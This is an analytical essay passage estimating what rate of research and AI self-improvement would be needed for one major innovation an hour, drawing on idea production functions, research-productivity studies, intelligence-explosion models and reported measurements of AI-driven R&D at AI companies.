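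The first two baselines are the least reliable. An average over ten thousand years hides any recent increase. If six of the two dozen general-purpose technologies appeared in the past century, the recent rate would be 0.06 a year, and increasing it to one an hour would require a factor of 146,000 instead of 3.7 million.

One conjecture a decade is a journalist's rough guess. VentureBeat contrasts it with ten days in November 2026, when AI systems helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and separate major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty. Two such results in ten days is 730 times the old rate, and one an hour would be 120 times the rate of those ten days. But journalists rarely write about periods without results, so a count from such a short period probably overstates the lasting rate.

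Even for basic innovations, the rate would have to rise by a factor of about 8,800 if the baseline is one a year, or about 1,900 if the old trend has continued and the rate is now 4.7 a year. That trend would produce hourly innovations without AI, but not until about 2740. If the rate doubled every ten years, as Kurzweil claims, going from 2.8 a year to one an hour would take about 116 years.

### More projects or faster ones

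In Haustein and Neuwirth's list, an invention took 30.2 years on average to reach the market. At 2.8 innovations a year, about 85 future basic innovations are therefore somewhere between invention and launch at any time. There are two extreme ways to get from there to one launch an hour:

- Each invention still takes thirty years, but firms develop about 265,000 of them at once.
- Firms still develop only 85 at once, but each one gets from invention to market in three and a half days.

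Any combination of the two improvements works if they multiply to about 3,100. For example, firms could develop 56 times as many inventions at once, each 56 times as fast. About 4,700 inventions would then be in development at any time, and each would take six and a half months. These figures include only the inventions that succeed.

People living through the first extreme would wait decades for a sudden jump in the rate of invention to show up fully in a list of innovations, while those living through the second would see it within a week.

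Either way, innovations would arrive at irregular intervals. If they followed a Poisson process with an average of one an hour, the chance of none in h hours would be e^(−h), which is 37% for one hour and 5% for three. The longest gap in a typical year would be nine or ten hours. There would be about 24 innovations a day, almost as many as in a decade at the 1976 rate. One day's count would therefore measure the rate nearly as precisely as a decade's count used to, provided that someone could tell straight away which innovations were major.

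### Minds that run a million times faster

Many claims about very rapid progress start from the speed of thought. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a computer emulation of a human brain running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces the passage, in which an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a brain writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed of a brain, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

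Bostrom's second figure is about right. At a millionfold speed, as in Vinge's example, a year of thinking takes about 32 seconds and a thousand years takes 8.8 hours, so such a mind has 114 years to think in every hour. Bostrom's teacup example is less accurate. He describes a 10,000-fold mind watching a teacup fall for several hours, but a cup dropped from one metre lands in 0.45 seconds, which would feel like 75 minutes to that mind.

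If all research and development sped up a million times, the world would get 2.8 million basic innovations a year, or one every 11 seconds. Under the strictest definition, which counts only general-purpose technologies, a breakthrough would still come only about every three hours and forty minutes.

This calculation makes three assumptions. The first is that the baseline would otherwise stay constant. The second is that the millionth invention is no harder than the first, although researchers may use up the easy ideas. Difficulty could also fall for a while. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, suggests that emulations would become easier to improve once the work moved from scanning brains to editing software, before diminishing returns set in. The third assumption is that everything else invention depends on, including factories, experiments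 and customers, speeds up as much as the thinking does.

One fast mind would also speed up research as a whole by far less than a million times. Suppose the world has ten million researchers who each work 2,000 hours a year. A mind of equal ability that runs a million times faster and never rests would do as much thinking as 4.4 million of them, raising the total by less than half. If the rate of invention rose in proportion to total thinking time, producing one basic innovation an hour would take about 7,000 such minds.

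Speed has an advantage over numbers when discoveries depend on one another, as the aeroplane depended on the engine. Suppose twenty inventions form a chain, and each takes five years of thought once the previous one is finished. The chain takes a century, and extra people can shorten it only by dividing up the work within each link. A mind running a million times faster would finish it in 53 minutes. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, gives an everyday example. Someone working ten times faster finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately find it only a little sooner than one.

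The figure of a million usually comes from comparing the speeds of computer chips and nerve cells. A commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimated the hardware such a speed might need, based on Nvidia's H100 chip and a language model with 175 billion connections. If every connection had its own multiplying circuit, the model would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100 devotes to such circuits. The commenter estimated that the model could then run one to two million times faster than a brain, assuming the brain runs at one or two thousand cycles a second. Yudkowsky says neurons fire around a hundred times a second, which would raise the ratio to about 18 million. Neither estimate accounts for how many cycles a machine needs for one useful thought.

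Under the commenter's design, 7,000 minds would need as much silicon as about two billion H100s, and the commenter thought human-level intelligence would probably require a much larger model. This design is a poor guide to what engineers would build, because one circuit can serve many connections in turn. But sharing circuits slows each mind, so a millionfold speedup could be very expensive even if it is physically possible.

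### Who has predicted hourly progress

The closest thing to a reasoned hourly figure comes from what Chalmers calls the "speed explosion", an argument he credits to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Chalmers quotes Yudkowsky's 1996 version, in which machines double computer speed in two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the series reaches its limit after four years.

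Neither of them worked out when the doublings would become hourly, but it follows from the series. After fourteen doublings, the machines are 16,384 times faster, the next doubling takes 64 minutes, and only about two hours of the four years remain. Hourly progress in this model is a brief stage of a runaway acceleration, so the model can't predict a steady number of breakthroughs a year. It also counts only doublings of computer speed, not other things the machines might invent.

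Chalmers did not expect the series to reach its limit, because the laws of physics would stop it. For the step from slightly superhuman AI to superintelligence, he thought "within years" was a reasonable guess and "within decades" a cautious one. He noted that some people would suggest days or less, but he did not adopt that figure. Yudkowsky had changed his mind by 2013, when he wrote that hardware speed probably wouldn't be a key continuing factor in an intelligence explosion and that he expected better algorithms to matter more. In a footnote he joked about a machine that takes over the world in four days and complains of having waited 20,000 subjective years for a delivery of proteins. Those numbers imply a mind running about 1.8 million times faster than a person's, but he used them to show how long the wait would feel, not to estimate how often discoveries would occur.

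The most explicit hourly claims come from the writer Tim Urban. In a story quoted in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, a computer reaches the understanding of a four-year-old child and, within an hour, produces a theory that unifies general relativity and quantum mechanics. Ninety minutes later, it is 170,000 times more intelligent than a person. This is a single great discovery, so it doesn't establish a rate of one every hour. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Urban also told an audience that a machine improving itself could soon be "jumping up an evolutionary step per hour". That rate applies to the machine's intelligence, not its inventions. Both claims illustrate a fast takeoff, much as Bear's story does, but neither provides a basis for calculating an acceleration factor.

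Leaders of AI companies have made claims that sound similar but imply no particular rate. *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Elon Musk both said in the summer of 2026 that the world was already in the singularity. Axios defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. This acceleration could happen at almost any speed. At the time, people still chose the research goals and checked the results.

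In December 2026, Altman said that one year of research with AI could rival 100 to 1,000 years of progress, according to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress*. If basic innovations sped up by the same factor, they would arrive every 31 hours at the low end and about every three hours at the high end. At the high end, the world would also get two or three general-purpose technologies a year. Altman expected computing power and institutions to limit the pace, and noted that a drug candidate found within weeks would still need trials, manufacturing and regulatory approval.

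## How much more invention comes from more research

A thousand times as much research would probably not produce a thousand times as many inventions. Researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's results, and the easy discoveries tend to come first. Economists have tried to measure both effects, and their estimates can be used to calculate how much research effort a given acceleration factor would take.

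### The idea production function

The usual starting point is a formula called the idea production function:

new knowledge per year = α × S^λ × A^φ

S is research effort, A is the existing stock of knowledge, and α is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much research output grows when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, a hundred times as many researchers produce a hundred times as much. If λ is 0.75, they produce about 32 times as much, and if it is 0.5, only ten times. Economists call this shortfall "stepping on toes".

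The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. Suppose the stock of knowledge doubles while research effort stays the same. If φ is 0.5, researchers produce 41% more each year, because earlier discoveries give them better tools. If φ is zero, their output doesn't change. If φ is −1, their output halves because the easy discoveries have already been made, which economists call "fishing out". Old knowledge can still be useful when φ is negative, but not enough to make up for the loss of the easy discoveries.

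Whenever φ is below 1, knowledge can grow at a steady percentage only if effort keeps growing too. In the long run:

growth rate of knowledge = λ × growth rate of effort / (1 − φ)

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use a λ of 0.75 and a φ of −1.4 for the economy as a whole. Research effort has grown by about 4% a year, so the formula gives 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. This is roughly how fast total factor productivity has grown. Economists measure technology by total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. The two rates roughly match because MacAskill and Moorhouse chose φ to fit the historical record.

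### Chips, crops and cancer

The best-known evidence for fishing out comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They calculated research productivity by dividing the growth rate of some output, such as the number of transistors on a chip, by the effective number of researchers. They calculated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

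Chip makers doubled the density of transistors about every two years for decades, but by the end of that period they needed more than 18 times as many researchers to do it as in the early 1970s. Research productivity had fallen by the same factor. Crop research grew between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on how it is defined, while soybean yields kept rising by about 1% a year and the growth of corn yields apparently slowed. Bloom and colleagues also compared the fall in cancer deaths with the number of published clinical trials. In 1985 each trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, and in 2006 to just over one. However, productivity in cancer research had risen in the decade before 1985.

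"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates that research effort across the whole US economy has grown roughly 20-fold since 1930, while the pace of technological progress has stayed about the same.

Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Is Science Slowing Down?*, about a conference on these findings, lists three explanations that participants offered. The best researchers may already have been in each field, so that expansion added only weaker ones. Universities may have become worse at organizing research. Or the easy discoveries may already have been made. Alexander favours the third explanation and illustrates it with two chemical elements. The discoverer of phosphorus found it in urine in the 1670s. To make element 117, an international team shipped a rare isotope from Tennessee to Russia, bombarded it with another isotope, and detected atoms that lasted a few milliseconds.

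Which explanation is right matters for AI, because copies of a good AI researcher would be as good as the original. The economist Noah Smith (2026), in *A golden age of science is coming*, quotes an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that the expansion of American research lowered researchers' average ability by 37% to 53%. AI copies would avoid that loss, but halving average ability explains only a factor of two, which leaves most of the 18-fold decline in chip research productivity unexplained.

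### Whether percentage growth is the right measure

Critics object that Bloom and colleagues compared a percentage growth rate with the number of researchers. A chip that goes from 1,000 transistors to 1,350 gains 350, while one that goes from 1 million to 1.35 million gains 350,000. Both grew by 35%, but if progress is measured by transistors added, researchers have become far more productive. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* also questions using percentages as the benchmark.

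Michael Webb, who co-wrote the paper, answered this at the conference, according to Slate Star Codex. He argued that a single discovery typically shrinks transistors by some percentage. If a new material makes them 5% smaller in one dimension, a manufacturer can fit 5% more on a chip, whether it held a hundred before or a million. Percentage growth is then a reasonable measure of how many discoveries were made. This argument works well for chips but less well for the whole economy, where a discovery may improve only one of thousands of products.

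Lists of inventions avoid this problem because they count discoveries directly. The trend fitted to basic innovations rose about 1.6-fold between 1930 and 1976. Research effort rose about sevenfold in the same period, at the average growth rate of 4.3% a year that Bloom and colleagues found. Each unit of effort therefore produced roughly a quarter as many basic innovations in 1976 as in 1930. The lists are unreliable in the ways already described, but they match the economic data in showing that research productivity fell.

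Alexander thinks nobody should have expected discoveries to increase in proportion to the number of researchers. Economic growth was about 2% a year in 1930, and if it had kept pace with the number of researchers, it would now be about 50%. Experimental psychology began with perhaps ten people who made ten discoveries worth a page in a textbook. There are now about a hundred thousand experimental psychologists, and nobody expects a hundred thousand such discoveries per generation. These examples are strong evidence against proportional returns, though Alexander admits they don't explain why returns diminish.

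A newer study, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), disputes the fishing-out explanation. It uses four decades of data on American firms and finds that they now get more patents per unit of research than they used to, but that the growth they achieve apart from their patenting has declined. According to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, a large enough supply of new researchers from AI would speed up economic growth if Bloom and colleagues are right, but may not help much if something other than ideas is holding growth back.

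The result is encouraging for the rate of invention, though, since it suggests that more research effort still produces more ideas. But most patents are minor. Park and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive patents stayed nearly constant while the total grew, so extra research may well yield many more small inventions and few additional large ones.

### Inventors who reach the same idea

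Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before his rival Elisha Gray reached the patent office. Brian Potter, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, gives other examples of near-simultaneous inventions. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented light bulbs in 1880, Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959, and Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle independently invented the jet engine in the 1930s.

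The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas (1922) collected 148 such cases and concluded, in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and doesn't depend on any one inventor. Their cases run from 1420 to 1901, according to Kevin Kelly (2010), and include five rival claimants to the steamboat and at least six to the electric railway. The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, added that besides the necessary knowledge and tools, there must be enough investigators working on the problem.

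If that is right, a sixth inventor of the steamboat would have added almost nothing to the rate of invention. But a list of duplicates can't show how common duplication is, because it leaves out things that only one person discovered and things that nobody discovered.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton used the Poisson model to estimate the share of possible discoveries that researchers miss. The model assumes that many people try for each possible discovery, that each person has a small chance of success, and that ties happen by luck. It predicts that two-way ties will greatly outnumber three-way ties, as they do on the lists. Simonton estimated an average of about one success per possible discovery. If the average were exactly one, researchers would miss 37% of the possible discoveries, make 37% once and make the other 26% two or more times.

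This implies a λ of roughly 0.45. With an average of one success, researchers find 63% of what there is to find. Doubling their effort raises the average to two and the share to 86%, which is 37% more discoveries. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that the true value of λ is above 0.5, and Simonton's method may exaggerate duplication, since historians often count inventions as the same when they differ in important ways.

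If λ is 0.5, raising the rate of basic innovation 3,100-fold, to one an hour, would take 3,100², or nearly ten million, times today's research effort. If λ is 0.75, it would take about 45,000 times today's effort. Neither figure includes the effect of fishing out, which would increase both as inventions accumulated.

Neither exponent could hold for such an increase if everyone kept working on the same problems. In the Poisson example, unlimited effort would raise the number of discoveries by only 58%, because the number of possible discoveries is fixed. The extra researchers would have to spread out over new questions. Smith expects AI agents to do this by working on many research questions in parallel. They could also check a shared record of what others are trying. But thousands of copies of one model might all start with the same approach, which would make duplication worse than it is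 among people.

### Exponential effort and linear progress

The AI researcher François Chollet was more pessimistic than the economists. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he argued that exponentially growing effort has produced only linear progress, the same amount in each period. The number of scientists grew about tenfold every fifty years in the twentieth century, yet he judged that physics may have advanced slightly less between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before.

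Chollet built a small model to explain this. It has 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random required effort between 0 and 100. Researchers enter the field one at a time. Each has 100 points of effort and picks the set of remaining discoveries with the greatest total impact that those points can cover. Over 100 runs, the first researcher achieved 801 points of impact on average, the second 310 and the third 246.

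He called this decline exponential, but after the first step the numbers fall more slowly than that. The first two researchers together achieve 1.39 times as much as the first alone, and the first three achieve 1.69 times as much. Those ratios are close to the square roots of two and three, 1.41 and 1.73. If total progress follows the square root of total effort, exponential growth in effort still produces exponential growth in progress, at half the rate, until the field starts to run out of discoveries.

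The difference matters for Chollet's second model, of an AI that researches intelligence and uses each discovery to speed up its search for the next. He assumed that the discoveries shrink exponentially. Their total then has a limit, like the shrinking gains that could stall Good's machines, so the AI's speed levels off while its discoveries keep getting smaller, and its progress falls towards zero. But if the discoveries shrink as slowly as they do in his first model, their total keeps growing and so does the AI's speed. The extra speed makes up for the smaller discoveries, so progress is steady rather than explosive for as long as the supply of discoveries lasts.

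Chollet presented the models as simple and untested against data. He also allowed that a new paradigm can open up a new set of discoveries, although he thought that important paradigms get harder to find too. He thought an AI whose computing resources grew exponentially could maintain linear progress, or do better if they grew fast enough.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI research effort to grow fast enough. They accept both stepping on toes and fishing out, and still think it more likely than not that AI will bring a century of technological progress in a decade. Their argument has four main steps:

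1. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and models of a given ability become about ten times cheaper to run. Together, these trends could support 25 times as many AI researchers each year, while human research effort grows by about 4%.
2. At some point AI will match the combined research effort of the world's roughly ten million human researchers. Total effort will then grow at nearly the machines' rate.
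3. In a conservative scenario, AI effort grows fivefold a year after that point, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. In an aggressive one it continues to grow 25-fold a year, or about a hundred-trillion-fold.
4. A century of progress in a decade requires total effort to grow only about 600-fold.

The figure of 600 comes from the idea production function. With λ at 0.75, research effort must jump 21.5-fold to make progress ten times faster. To sustain that pace as ideas get harder to find, effort must then grow 40% a year instead of the usual 4%, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. The product is about 620. If λ is 0.5, the first jump is 100-fold and the product is about 2,900. Both figures are far below ten million, so the conclusion hardly depends on λ.

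It doesn't depend much on rejecting Chollet's view either. Suppose he was right that science needs ten times the effort for each additional fifty years' worth of progress. Effort that grows fivefold a year increases tenfold in about 17 months, so the next fifty years' worth of progress would take that long. With diminishing returns of this kind, faster progress takes much more effort, but it is still possible if effort grows fast enough, and the disagreement is mostly about whether it can.

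In the conservative scenario, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate more than 300 years of progress in ten, an acceleration factor of about 30. If basic innovations sped up equally from 2.8 a year, one would arrive about every four days. The aggressive scenario differs from this less than its hundred-trillion-fold increase in research effort suggests, because in the function they use, progress eventually speeds up by the ratio of the new growth rate of effort to the usual one. As continuous rates, growth of 25-fold a year is about 80 times the usual 4%, so progress would settle at about 80 times its normal speed, or one basic innovation every 39 hours. One an hour would require an acceleration factor about forty times larger. A sudden jump in effort could push progress above its long-run speed for a while, but the easy discoveries would then run out sooner.

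The weakest part of the calculation is how far it extrapolates. Economists estimated the exponents from 85 years in which research effort grew by about 4% a year, but MacAskill and Moorhouse apply them to growth of 400% or more. They also tried a more pessimistic function in which output rises only with the logarithm of effort, so that each tenfold increase adds the same amount. With that function, ten million times the effort raises the growth of technology to 19.6% a year, about 13 times its usual rate. They concede that the case is no longer clear once they add fishing out back in.

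Their basic function also assumes that research consists only of thinking. To allow for experiments and equipment, they raise the requirement to a 10,000-fold increase in effort. They say that even the conservative scenario provides a ten-billion-fold increase, but the table of scenarios in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a ten-million-fold increase. The smaller figure is still a thousand times the requirement.

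### Machines that change the curve

All these estimates treat AI as extra researchers with the same diminishing returns as human ones. Smith argues that AI can do things that human researchers can't, "even in groups". If so, the exponents estimated from human research may not apply to AI.

His main example is the burden of knowledge. Scientists need decades of training and then years of reading to reach the frontier of their field, and by then many are too old to have very new ideas. Each discovery adds to what the next generation must learn. Hiring more people doesn't remove this burden, because when a team divides up the reading, nobody on it knows everything. An AI system can absorb a whole literature quickly, show human scientists where the frontier is, and move to a new subject more easily than they can.

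The burden of knowledge is one reason φ is so low in the idea production function, so φ would be higher if AI escaped that burden. Raising φ from −1.4 to −0.4 would eventually make progress 1.7 times as fast for the same growth in research effort. If AI were instead ten times better than people at every kind of research, α would rise. Progress would speed up at first, but fishing out would gradually erode the gain in speed. Knowledge would grow ever faster without any growth in effort only if φ rose above 1.

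Smith's evidence comes mostly from the few weeks before he wrote. It includes Anthropic's drug-development partnerships, whose results were still largely preclinical, and advances Google reported in fusion reactor design and quantum computing. He calls these efforts minor and preliminary. He accepts that AI might eventually run into diminishing returns, but expects a golden age of some decades first. A few weeks of good results can't show that φ has risen, because they could equally come from a one-time rise in α. A higher φ would show up only over time, as researchers' output held up better while the stock of knowledge grew.

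## The feedback loop in which AI improves AI research

MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed that AI research effort would grow at a steady rate, fivefold a year in their conservative scenario. But that rate could rise, because AI systems also do research on AI. A better algorithm lets the same chips run more copies of a system, or a more capable one, which can speed up the search for the next algorithm. Whether this loop keeps speeding up depends mainly on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

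### Returns on reinvested thinking

In Yudkowsky's 1996 series, each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The series assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, but Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that chip makers have needed more and more labour and capital to keep doubling.

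By 2013 Yudkowsky had restated the problem as one of returns on reinvested thinking. A mind can use its thinking to develop better algorithms or hardware, which let it think more. Each round of improvement makes a larger one possible if the returns are high, but if they are low, the mind works harder and harder for shrinking gains.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to estimate these returns for AI software in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assumed that AI systems could do every part of AI research and that the number of chips stayed fixed. The loop then has four steps:

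1. AI systems do research on AI software, which includes algorithms, training data, and the tools that let a model act on a computer.
2. The research yields better software.
3. The same chips can now run more AI researchers, or better ones.
4. The larger workforce returns to step 1.

This account of the loop excludes chips because chip factories take years to build, whereas a company can start using an improved model almost at once. In practice the supply of chips would probably keep growing, which would make the loop faster.

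### Fading, exponential and faster than exponential

Eth and Davidson summarize the returns to AI research as r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles. A quality improvement also counts as a doubling if it adds as much useful thinking as doubling efficiency would.

If r is 1, each doubling of software takes twice as much work as the last. More generally, it takes 2^(1/r) times as much. Once AI does all the research, each doubling of software also doubles the workforce. The time for each doubling, as a multiple of the time for the one before, is therefore

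2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last if r is below one, and less time if r is above one. In Forethought's toy example, a single AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling takes two papers, or two months. The AI can then do the work of two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the second takes three months and the third takes four and a half, so progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, it is finished in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. Hanson's objection to Vinge was based on the same arithmetic.

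The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Successive doubling times, days | Time for five doublings | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 300 days | Never finishes |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 152 days | Never finishes |
| 1.2 | 30, 27, 24, 22, 19 | 122 days | 279 days |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | 74 days | 82 days |

Progress can be fast for a while even if it eventually fades. With r at 0.7, AI software would improve about 30-fold in ten months before slowing down. With r at exactly 1, progress would be only exponential, but the software would be about 4,000 times as efficient after a year.

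In Fermi's reactor, a k above one was enough for exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time, but an r above one means that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

In the idea production function, r equals λ / (1 − φ). MacAskill and Moorhouse's values for the whole economy, 0.75 for λ and −1.4 for φ, give an r of 0.31, and each doubling would take 4.6 times as long as the last. The loop can therefore speed up only if research on AI software has much higher returns than research in general. For a given r, duplicated work doesn't change the threshold of one, but it makes doubling times shorten or lengthen more slowly. With r at 3 and λ at 0.5, each doubling takes 79% as long as the last, instead of 63% without duplicated work.

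### Estimates of r

It is possible to estimate r before AI research is fully automated, because human researchers have been improving AI software for years. The usual method is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For example, across many kinds of algorithm, the median efficiency gain on large problems was 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. That gives an r of about 4, though Eth and Davidson advise treating this figure with particular caution.

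Most of the narrower estimates they collected come from the research group Epoch.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Learning from less data by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson put the most weight on image recognition, the field in the table closest to modern AI. They then raised the estimate because it leaves out techniques that improve a model after its main training, and because it counts only efficiency gains, although new abilities have mattered more. Correcting for either omission might double r. Their best guess for r was between 1 and 4.

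An r this high is consistent with Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity has fallen. Chip makers needed ever more researchers, but transistor density doubled so often that r was well above one. Davidson had earlier estimated an r of about 7 for computer hardware and about 5 for graphics chips, and thought both might be somewhat too high.

A more serious problem with the software estimates is that researchers also had more and more computing power for experiments over the same years, so some of the progress credited to them may have come from the extra computers. Each new scale of hardware may also have given researchers new easy improvements to find, which they would not get if the scale stopped growing. Eth and Davidson lowered their range to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed number of chips, which leaves open whether progress would speed up or slow down. They still thought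 an explosion "at least decently likely", partly because more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs and because small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

Later estimates are similar. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three subfields of AI. They calculate that if r stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else limited progress, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

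The assumption that r stays constant matters a great deal at the low end of this range. In the simple model above, the pace of progress is proportional to software efficiency raised to the power 1 − 1/r. A tenfold increase in pace therefore takes a 130-fold improvement in software if r is 1.9, but a millionfold improvement if r is 1.2. Software that much better may be physically possible, but r must fall to zero as software approaches its limits, and nobody knows where those limits are.

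Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also co-authors, so the paper isn't an independent check on the 2025 analysis. Chan and colleagues write that if the experiments needed to find improvements must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion. It is unknown whether the experiments must grow this way.

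### How short a generation can get

The formula for doubling times treats improvement as continuous, but a company has to finish a new model before using it to help build the next one. Ord calls the length of each cycle the generation time and shows that it matters more than the size of each improvement.

If every generation takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year. Each makes a finite improvement, so ability is still finite at the end of the year. Infinite progress in a finite time therefore requires infinitely many generations, whose lengths must shrink towards zero. They must also shrink fast enough for the total time to be finite. If the second generation takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter and so on, the total grows without limit. In Yudkowsky's series, each generation takes half as long as the one before, so the total is finite.

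Generations of AI systems are long today, with the largest training runs taking three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Eth and Davidson expected retraining to delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it, because companies could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next run. For example, if training became 30 times as efficient, a company could train a system ten times as large in a third of the time. Ord accepts that generations could become much shorter but thinks it highly unlikely that their length could approach zero.

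A minimum generation time would prevent a mathematical singularity but not very rapid progress. If no doubling in Yudkowsky's series could take less than three months, the doubling times would be 24, 12, 6, 3, 3, 3 months and so on. Speed would grow 16-fold every year from then on. Ord expects something with roughly this shape:

- At first, AI progress is exponential at the speed of human research.
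- As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and the growth rate rises.
- When generations can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential.
- Eventually the improvements run out and ability levels off.

Growth is faster than exponential only in the second phase. Someone who measured rising growth rates during that phase could easily conclude that they would rise forever. In Ord's example, ability grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If this pattern continued, ability would grow faster than any exponential but never become infinite.

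His argument includes no estimate of how short a generation can get or how much each one will improve, so it gives no date or acceleration factor. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

### Cheaper AI labour and more capable AI labour

Ord also objects that models like Eth and Davidson's don't really describe an intelligence explosion. They measure how efficiently a computer can run AI researchers, so the explosion is in the amount of labour. These models let quantity replace quality without limit. For example, Tadepalli (2026) writes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, under the standard assumptions, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

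Tadepalli therefore splits AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. The loop can sustain an explosion only if both improve fast enough.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do become the bottleneck. If people must do a tenth of the work and no task can substitute for another, research can go at most ten times as fast, even with unlimited AI labour. Tadepalli's main calculation lets tasks partly substitute for one another, which raises that ceiling to about 370 times. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the same chips must be shared among them. Total AI labour stays fixed while ideas get harder to find, so progress slows.

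Each condition has its own version of r, which must exceed one. For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the computing power needed for a fixed task falls at a rate of 0.92 a year (in logarithmic terms), while research effort grows at 0.86. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 1.07. For capability, he estimates an r of 3.45.

The capability figure requires several more assumptions. There is no public list of all AI research tasks, so Tadepalli used the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of this growth to software and the rest to computing power, and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

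That last step may be too generous, because it assumes that only length makes a task hard for AI. Ord notes that even an infinite time horizon would show perfect reliability only on the kinds of task in METR's collection, and would not rule out weaknesses in creativity or learning on the job.

Because the inputs are so uncertain, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of them. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. A more informative result is that efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else combined.

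Unlike Eth and Davidson, Tadepalli doesn't assume that AI research is already fully automated. But his model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers. It leaves out limits on the computing power for training and experiments, so the true conditions for an explosion are probably stricter.

### What AI companies have measured

By the autumn of 2026, some parts of the loop were visible inside AI companies, though most of the large figures describe a single task or input. Tom's Hardware's *anthropic says claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged* reports a test in which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks each new model to speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and an unreleased model made it run 52 times as fast in April 2026. The typical Anthropic engineer was also merging eight times as much code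 as in earlier years, although Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. At OpenAI, the researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 a day over the summer of 2026, according to Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*.

Anthropic published a broader figure in September as part of Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervised. The method, as described in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), was as follows:

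1. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages for July 2026.
2. It sorted them into 378 detailed categories.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation on a scale from no AI to full autonomy.

AI was not fully autonomous in any category, but it at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work. A Claude model did the rating, so any tendency to overrate its own contribution would inflate the result.

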